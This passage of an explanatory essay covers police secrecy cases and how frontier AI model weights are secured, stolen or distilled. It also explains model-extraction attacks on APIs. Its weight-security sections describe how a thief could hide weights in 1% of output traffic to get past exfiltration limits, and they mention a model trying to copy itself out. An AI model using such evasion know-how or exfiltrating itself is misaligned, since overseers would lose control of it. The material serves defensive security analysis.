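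The VEP may need to change. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the large number of flaws AI is expected to find calls for a new process. A yearly review looks too slow if others can find the same flaw within days.

### EncroChat

EncroChat sold phones with encrypted messaging to about 60,000 people, many of them criminals. French investigators traced its servers to Roubaix, in northern France. From 1 April 2020 they used those servers to send the phones software that copied messages and passed them to the police. French and Dutch police shared the messages through Europol, the European Union's police agency, with other forces, including Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA). For more than two months, officers could read about drug shipments and sometimes planned murders, while the users thought their phones were secure.

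European human rights law gives police little freedom to sacrifice a victim to protect a source. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. British police often respond by warning the person without revealing how they learned of the threat. The National Crime Agency said British officers dealt with more than 200 threats to life during the EncroChat operation. Dutch police learned from EncroChat messages that a gang was converting shipping containers into cells and a torture chamber. They warned the intended victims, who went into hiding, and raided the site on 22 June.

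Police actions do not seem to have revealed the operation. According to Vice, some users complained in May that they could no longer wipe their phones, and EncroChat's technicians then found the police software on a handset. On the night of 12 June the company warned its users that a government had compromised the network and told them to throw their phones away. When the police announced the operation on 2 July, the NCA had counted 746 arrests in Britain. By June 2023 Europol had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide.

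Prosecutors then used the messages as evidence in open court. British law generally bars them from using messages intercepted during transmission, which helps to keep interception methods secret. They can use messages copied from storage under a suitable warrant, so defendants argued about when the software had copied the messages. In February 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that the software had copied them from storage on the phones, which allowed the prosecutions to continue.

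France still refused to reveal how the software worked, calling it a defence secret. In April 2022 its Constitutional Council upheld the law that allowed this refusal. Defendants could therefore read the messages but not fully check how the police had obtained them. In April 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union limited such secrecy by holding that a criminal court must disregard evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a decisive influence on the court's findings.

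### Parallel construction

Police can also avoid mentioning a secret source by finding another way to obtain the same evidence, which American officials call parallel construction. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from wiretaps, informants and intelligence intercepts. A former federal agent said officers would hear that a certain vehicle would be at a certain place. State police would find a reason to stop it and have a dog search it for drugs. The agents would then present the case as if it had begun with the traffic stop.

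The method closely resembles sending a reconnaissance aircraft before attacking a target found through Ultra. Its defenders argue that the drugs are real, that the stop has its own legal basis, and that courts have long let police protect informants. Their argument about the stop has support in *Whren v. United States* (1996), where the US Supreme Court held that an officer who sees a traffic offence may stop the car even if he has another motive.

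The objection is that a defendant cannot challenge a search he does not know about. American courts generally exclude evidence that police found by following up an illegal search, unless the police also obtained it from an independent source. A stop made because of a secret tip is not independent of the tip. If the prosecution hides the tip, neither the defence nor the judge can ask whether the original surveillance was lawful. The hidden material might also help the defence, for example by showing that an informant was unreliable.

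Secrecy of this kind can mislead even the US Supreme Court. In 2012 the government told the court that prosecutors would notify defendants when using evidence derived from a warrantless surveillance programme. The court mentioned this safeguard in February 2013 when it rejected a challenge to the programme. Prosecutors had not been giving such notice, and began to do so only that October.

### Who may ask about the source

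A defendant can ask a British judge how the police found him, as a U-boat commander found by an aircraft could not, although the right has limits. In *Rowe and Davis v United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may withhold evidence to protect national security or secret police methods, but only when this is strictly necessary and the procedure makes up for the disadvantage to the defence. The court found the trial unfair because the prosecution had decided what to withhold without asking the trial judge.

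In 2015 the FBI took over a website that distributed images of child abuse, and used a secret method to identify visitors who were browsing anonymously through Tor. A defendant in Washington state asked to see the code. Mozilla, whose Firefox browser shares much of its code with Tor's, asked the court to make the government disclose to it first any flaw the code exploited, so that it could protect its users. The judge refused Mozilla's request. He accepted that the defence needed the code and that the government had good reason to keep it secret, so he excluded the evidence. In March 2017 the prosecutors dropped the charges rather than reveal the code.

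## Where model weights must be copied to be used

The FBI kept its code secret by giving up a prosecution. An AI company would have to shut down its service to protect its weights just as completely, because every group of machines that answers customers needs a copy. While the service runs, the risk of theft depends on where the copies are and who or what can read them.

Developers and officials often discuss that risk using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company. They also defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

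| Level | Strongest attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, compares attackers at the top level to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. They would have years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

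### From training to a reply

During training, the weights are in the memory of many accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic. The training program also saves them to disk at intervals, so that a breakdown does not destroy weeks of work. Developers can encrypt the disks, but the training program and some researchers still need readable weights. An intruder who takes over one of these researchers' accounts may reach the weights too. Thiergart (2025) mentioned in *Security*, a conference talk, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines.

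Once training ends, the developer can encrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes one way to do this, though Anthropic may not serve its own models this way. One key encrypts the weights, and a separate key service holds a second key that encrypts the first. The developer can then put the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage and destroy the unencrypted original.

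A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it, though he might keep it in the hope of getting the key later. The key service is therefore a better target. It decrypts keys for anyone on a list of permissions, so an intruder with the right administrator account could add himself to the list. A cloud company that runs the key service could technically do the same. A developer can avoid this by running its own service, but a secure one is difficult to build.

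The encrypted file then travels to a data centre. Network operators and storage staff along the way can reach only the encrypted version. The weights become readable again when a server loads them. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* explains that on an ordinary server, several layers of software, including the operating system, can read a program's memory. The people who administer that software can usually read the memory too.

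The server also has to divide a large model among several accelerators. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, the model needs at least six, and engineers might use eight to leave room for the customers' text. Each would hold 125 gigabytes of weights, and the eight would exchange intermediate results over fast links. A thief would need all eight parts but could take them from different groups of machines, because every group holds the same weights.

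Cryptographers know how to compute on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the technique too immature for models of this size, so the accelerators need unencrypted weights. The weights stay unencrypted in the accelerators' memory for as long as the service runs, and the program that produces the answers can read all of them.

Each new version of a model goes through the same steps. If somebody finds a flaw in a program that is allowed to decrypt the weights, the developer must also revoke that program's permission at the key service. Otherwise an intruder could run the old program and exploit the flaw.

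Deleting a model is harder than turning off a server, because copies may remain on local disks, in backups and at partners' sites. Destroying an encryption key makes the files that depend on it unreadable everywhere, but doesn't affect unencrypted copies. Developers also may not want to delete a model completely. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so retiring one of them reduces the number of copies but leaves at least one to guard.

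### How many copies, and where

A service with 100,000 accelerators in groups of eight could hold 12,500 copies of the trillion-weight model in memory at once, in addition to the encrypted files it loads them from. These figures are only an illustration, because the leading developers do not publish the size of their main models, how many copies they run, or a full list of the sites that hold them.

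Published information shows that companies other than the developer hold many of the copies. Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon copies each supplier's models into accounts it runs in every Bedrock region, and the suppliers cannot enter those accounts. This keeps customers' text away from the developer, but it means Anthropic relies on Amazon to protect the weights there. Amazon has offered Claude models from regions that include Frankfurt, Tokyo and Sydney.

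VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a statement in which OpenAI named Microsoft as its technology partner and said that third parties could reach its most capable models only through an interface. OpenAI has since signed computing contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. In 2025 it also announced data centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. These agreements do not show which sites hold the weights of its newest models, since a company can use a data centre for other work.

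Google even lets customers run Gemini models in their own buildings, including on machines with no internet connection. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a design that would let other developers offer something similar while keeping control of their weights. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, companies will build many future AI data centres outside the West.

Developers can impose conditions on these hosts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security standard that the company first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Partners that host the model must have equivalent controls, including approval for access, code review by several people, and protection against insiders. Outsiders cannot check how well each partner complies. An attacker can also choose which site to target, so the weights are only as secure as they are at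 the least secure site, as elsiejang1 points out.

### Fewer people and narrower access

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. A later RAND report on protecting research know-how treats weights as easier to protect than know-how, because a developer can centralise them. This is true of the stored originals, but a large service needs readable copies in many places. Its developer can still limit who handles those copies and how.

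At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. These checks apply to people, so one stolen account is less likely to expose the weights, but the serving software still reads them all day without needing approval. Two dishonest employees could also approve each other's requests.

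Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover the risk from "sophisticated" insiders or attacks by states that specifically target the company. Anthropic classed employees as potential sophisticated insiders if they had continuing access to systems that process weights, or could request temporary access.

The SL5 draft is much stricter. Anyone entering the most sensitive rooms without an escort would need the most thorough background check and would have to work with another cleared person. The drafters are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

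Thiergart and colleagues would also put every machine that reads the most sensitive weights into a "weight enclave", a separate network that runs only tested and signed programs. Experiments that do not need direct access to the weights would run elsewhere. An intruder could not simply install a copying program in the enclave, but might find a flaw in an approved one or combine several harmless operations into a harmful one. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current systems have no mechanism against such combinations. Two possible remedies are to have the accelerator check the whole sequence of tasks, or to allow only a small set of programs that engineers have verified both separately and together.

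These restrictions slow research. Researchers who need to read or alter the weights directly, for example to study how a model reaches its answers, would have to get their programs approved before each new experiment.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief has to move a very large file. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that copying the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for a thief who had broken into much of its network. In 2025 it described these controls as preliminary.

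The time a thief needs to transfer the weights is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If the security team needs two days to notice and block the transfer, the thief has the whole file at the faster speed but only about 2% of it at the slower one.

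The limit has to allow for compression. Engineers often store each weight in half a byte with little loss of quality, and a thief who did the same would halve both of those times.

The SL5 draft would build the limit into hardware, so that it would still work if the monitoring failed, an intruder controlled the software, or a model tried to copy itself out. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to go on encrypted disks under physical guard. The draft acknowledges that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

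They also state the method's assumption that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. A popular public service may not meet it. Suppose the service writes a trillion tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word and takes up about four bytes. It then sends out 4 trillion bytes of text a day, an average of about 370 megabits a second. Every six hours, it sends as many bytes as the weights contain.

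A limit of 1 megabit a second would block almost all of this service's answers, and a limit high enough to let them through would leave enough room to send out the weights. A thief who controlled the serving software could hide the weights in 1% of the normal output and copy them all in about 25 days, without having to increase total traffic. Images and video would give the thief more room because they take up far more bytes than text.

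The developer could instead limit how fast each group of machines sends data out. A group that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends only about 0.3 megabits a second, so a limit of 1 megabit a second would not slow it down. A thief who controlled one group would again need 93 days. But if he controlled 1,000 groups, each could send a different thousandth of the file, and he would have all of it in a little over two hours. Extra copies weaken this defence because each has its own connection to the outside.

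A developer therefore needs to check what data leaves the enclave, as well as how much. It can compare the bytes sent to each customer with the number of tokens the model generated, and look for data hidden in the text. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest sending less, for instance by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or by sending only the combined results of many calculations. This could work well for a company's own research but would help a chat service less, because its customers want the full answers.

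### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets fewer people and programs read a model's weights while it is running. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system cannot read. It disables the tools that engineers normally use to inspect a running program. It can also sign a report stating which program is in the protected area.

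*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a system that uses an attestation report to protect users' messages. A developer can protect weights in the same way. The server proves that its processor and accelerator are genuine and in confidential mode, using keys that the manufacturers burned into the hardware. The user's computer then compares a fingerprint of the server's software with a published one. For weights, the key service would make this comparison and release the decryption key only if the fingerprints matched.

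Early trusted execution environments (TEEs) had little memory and needed specially written software. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes a newer kind, confidential virtual machines, which behave much like ordinary rented servers. Google, Microsoft and Tencent offer them.

With this protection, a cloud company's administrators could run the machines without being able to read the weights. An intruder who took over everything outside the protected area would get only encrypted data. The protection would also keep users' messages private, and a thief would have to break it to get either the messages or the weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services with this protection by mid-2027.

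The program inside the protected area must still be trustworthy, because it can read everything there. A signed report shows which program is running but not whether it has a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone involved be able to inspect the source code. Each party could then build the program independently and check that all the builds are identical. This guards against tampering with the deployed version, but inspectors can still miss a mistake in the source code.

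Encrypting customers' messages can also make stolen data harder to spot. If the program encrypts each reply so that only the customer can read it, a monitor outside the protected area can count the bytes but cannot tell whether they contain an answer or part of the weights. Any check of the contents would have to run inside that area, where a thief who had taken over the program might disable it.

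The hardware has weaknesses too. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's encrypted service, lists several remaining risks. An attacker might learn secrets from the timing of operations, or from a chip's power use if he can get close enough to measure it. He can also see the timing and size of messages, and whoever operates the machines can always turn them off.

In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail on the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attack required physical access to a server, but less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers also obtained keys that the processors use to sign their reports, which let them make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. This also undermined the protection of NVIDIA accelerators, which relies partly on the processor's report. Two related attacks, WireTap and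 Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier and targeted machines with older memory. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to withstand physical attacks.

The SL5 draft confirms that the problem remained in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues write that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on a protected area in the main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. They also note that makers of commercial hardware exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider. Nevo and colleagues had required protection against such attacks for both SL4 and SL5.

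Confidential computing defends strongly against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but less so against somebody who can open the server. That limits its value at partners' sites and in foreign data centres, where the developer has least control over who enters the building. Better accelerators could resist tampering or erase their secrets when they detect it, but chipmakers need years to design such features.

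### How well protected the leading models are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both as below SL3.

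Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact level, but not the general conclusion. According to Faisal, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and states that use newly discovered flaws in its own risk report of August 2026, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security to stop them.

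Outsiders can also sometimes get past the outer defences. In September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI's systems during security testing and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). This does not show they could have reached the weights, which a developer may keep behind further barriers.

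Most standards for better protection are still being written. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, on the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that the draft followed from the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 draft and a separate government framework (NIST, 2026). The European standards body ETSI has already published requirements for platforms that host AI models, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

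The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its draft forbids any connection between the secure network and the outside world, so it is not a plan for a public chat service. It is meant mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, work that the task force expects to become more valuable than serving customers.

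RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a way for a data centre to answer outside requests at SL5. Data would enter and leave through separate links, each physically able to carry data in only one direction, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND believes such a centre could be built with existing technology. But it would have limited connections and fixed software, and few people could enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects rather than general use.

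As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have confirmed that its most capable model's weights were stolen. Faisal's account of the latest reviews describes weak defences but no theft. Two earlier leaks involved less advanced models and people who already had legitimate access. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA weights online about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

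The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer might not notice. A developer that did notice might prefer not to announce it.

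## What a model's answers give away, and what restricted access protects

A rival can learn from a model without breaking into a server. He can open an account, or pay somebody who has one, and study the answers. From them he can learn that a capability exists, work out some of the weights, or collect enough examples to train an imitator. A developer can limit this by letting fewer people use the model, which is the closest an AI company comes to using a secret sparingly.

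### Knowing that something is possible

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The company published graphs showing that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think, but not the training method. Other developers could now see that the approach worked and roughly how well, which gave them a good reason to spend computing time on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Its researchers may have been pursuing the idea already, so the timing does not prove that they followed OpenAI.

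A company can reveal what its model can do without giving anyone access. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, competitors learned that a model could now do this, although few could try it.

### Recovering part of a model

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that answers can also reveal some of a model's weights. They tested models that OpenAI was then selling.

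Just before a language model chooses its next token, it has reduced the text so far to a list of numbers called a hidden state. A final table of weights, W, turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden state

W has one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden state. A standard function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

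Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the hidden state has 1,024 numbers. Each prompt produces a list of 50,000 scores, but every list is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 columns of W. An attacker who collects the lists from 2,000 prompts will find that he can calculate all the rest from 1,024 of them, and so he learns the width of the hidden state. The same calculation gives him W, except that its columns are mixed together in a way he does not know.

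OpenAI's service gave probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers raised a few tokens at a time to the top, read their probabilities and corrected for the amount they had added. They could rebuild the full list of scores by repeating this across the vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the final tables of two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their hidden states are 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more widely used model, but did not publish it. They estimated that recovering its full table would cost under $2,000. They warned the companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers' score adjustments from affecting the probabilities it returned. Within days of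 the paper's publication, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues, working independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of gpt-3.5-turbo.

The recovered table is a small part of a large model. In the largest version of GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, it holds about 618 million of 175 billion weights, or 0.35%. The attack works only because the model's last step is a simple multiplication, so it does not recover the more complicated layers before that step.

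*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes a way to copy what an embedding model does without recovering any of its weights. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers that a search engine can compare with other lists. The researchers bought these lists from commercial services and trained their own models to produce similar lists. For about $200, they reproduced much of the original models' search performance.

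### Training an imitator

Distillation applies the same idea to language models. A developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the useful answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The strong model can also grade the weaker model's attempts, so that training rewards the better ones, or write new problems for the weaker model to practise on.

A few thousand of a model's answers can be enough to teach another model a narrow skill. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 in 2024 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters also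 found Chinese military researchers training systems on American models' outputs.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Google mentioned one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to the legal news site Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the fullest account, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies.

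| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies on politically sensitive subjects that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, and the use of computers and images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns used about 24,000 accounts in total, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each, no more than a busy ordinary customer might have. This hid the distillers' requests among ordinary traffic, much as a navy that had broken an enemy's code might hide a few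 extra finds among hundreds of patrols.

Anthropic detected them by comparing accounts. Hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skills, and some of the accounts shared payment methods and timing. But the resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones, so detection did not quickly end the problem. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

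On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. It accuses Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and puts the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

Their advisory recommended that American developers share information about suspicious accounts and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. Altering responses is a form of deception, and it could harm an honest customer whom the developer suspects by mistake. It also may not fool a careful distiller. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

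### How much distillation explains

The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, and sources disagree about why. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

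Chinese officials discussed the practice with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, they defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. The technique is indeed standard, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems. The objection to these campaigns is therefore mainly that they use false accounts and break terms of use.

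The advisory also contains a mistake. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions, but the dates and the list cannot both be correct. The error does not refute the broader accusation, which Anthropic's account supports in part, but it is a reason to treat the advisory's details with care.

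The published figures do not settle the dispute. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation on that scale could not replace the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text. It could matter much more in the later stages, where developers use far fewer examples to teach reasoning and coding. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's overall role.

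Both sides of this argument have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports American limits on chip exports to China, which look ineffective if Chinese developers progress rapidly without relying on American models. The Chinese developers prefer to credit their own engineers. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the examples from American models, but no developer seems to have published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

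### A distilled model and a stolen one

A thief who copies the weights has the same model, while a distiller has a different model that has learned from a sample of the original's behaviour. How much the quality of its answers differs from the original's depends on the sample, the task and the model the distiller started with.

DeepSeek measured this with its own models in the paper that introduced R1. The company trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a mathematics contest (AIME 2024), a set of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

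| Model | Weights | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Trained by trial and error, without R1's examples | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The larger distilled model came fairly close to R1 with less than a twentieth of the weights, and did much better than a model of the same size trained on its own solutions. Part of the remaining gap is due to the distilled model's smaller size rather than distillation. DeepSeek also trained it on R1's full reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot get from an American model.

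In an earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that the models had copied its style and gained little on tasks that were rare in the training examples.

This may explain two claims about Chinese models that seem to conflict. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Reuters reported that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. A distilled model can match the original on the skills its developer chose to copy and still be weaker elsewhere.

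A distiller must already have a capable model and the chips to train it, while a thief needs only enough chips to run the stolen one. The thief can also study the model's inner workings and remove its safeguards through further training. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to have the original's safeguards either, because distillers don't try to copy them. But when the developer releases a better model, a distiller can start asking it questions, as MiniMax did, while the thief still has only the old one.

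### Who gets access, and why

Restricting access makes distillation harder, because an imitator needs many answers. Yet developers have usually had other reasons for doing it.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to prevent misuse. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The restriction also kept most would-be distillers away from the model, but that was not its stated purpose.

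In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but held back the largest version for fear people would use it to write fake news and spam. By August two recent Brown University graduates had built their own version from OpenAI's published description, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own largest version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers some time to study the risks, but it could not last long once others knew the method.

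OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 because the US government asked it to, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In June, a presidential order had called for a voluntary arrangement to let officials see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. These measures temporarily reduced what rivals could learn from the models, but neither company chose them for that purpose.

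Hidden reasoning is the clearest example of restricting access to protect a model. When OpenAI released o1, it showed customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The full text is valuable to a distiller because it shows each step of a solution. OpenAI also wanted to check the reasoning for signs of deception or manipulation, which meant leaving the text unpolished and therefore unsuitable for customers.

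Hiding a model's reasoning only partly protects it. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Reasoning reconstructed this way may differ from what the model used, but it can still be good training material. Hiding the reasoning also means that customers pay for text they cannot read or check.

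If a company lets only its employees use a model, outsiders get no answers to copy, and the company can still use the model to write code and run experiments. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could automate much of its research this way without the public or the government noticing. When millions of customers use a model, outsiders can see what it can do.

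Anthropic recently went a step further by putting off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the time would go towards better security for its weights and better alignment, meaning the training that makes a model behave as intended. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The delay protects the next model more completely than any limit on access, since nobody can steal or distil a model that does not exist, but it does nothing for the models already on sale.

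### The cost in revenue

A company that restricts a model only to slow down imitators gives up a lot of sales for a fairly small gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns $1 billion a month until rivals match it, which takes them eight months if they can distil it and twelve if they cannot. An open release then earns $8 billion. To do as well over twelve months, a restricted release must earn at least two-thirds as much each month, or about $670 million. If a few selected partners pay only $200 million a month, the company earns $2.4 billion.

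The company's researchers can use the model whether or not customers can, so internal work is a reason to hold back sales only if there are not enough chips for both, or if an imitator would do the company unusual harm. Both could be true of a model that greatly speeds up AI research.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was postponing its next model. The headline is misleading, because the company postponed training, not the release of a finished model. It kept selling all its current models, so the rise in its share price is weak evidence of what it would cost to withhold one of them.

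### What outsiders can check

Restricted access also limits who can test a model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Secrecy may not have been the reason. But an institute without a legal right to test a model needs the developer's consent, and if the model is also unavailable to the public, independent researchers cannot test it instead.

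Even an evaluator with unusually good access may be unable to publish what it saw. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data and documents at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from using AI in the research, but it was considerably uncertain about this.

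METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether important findings depended on them. The assessment includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss.

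These conditions make it harder for a company to use secrecy to hide an unwelcome conclusion. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of that report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But METR was also able to say that it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

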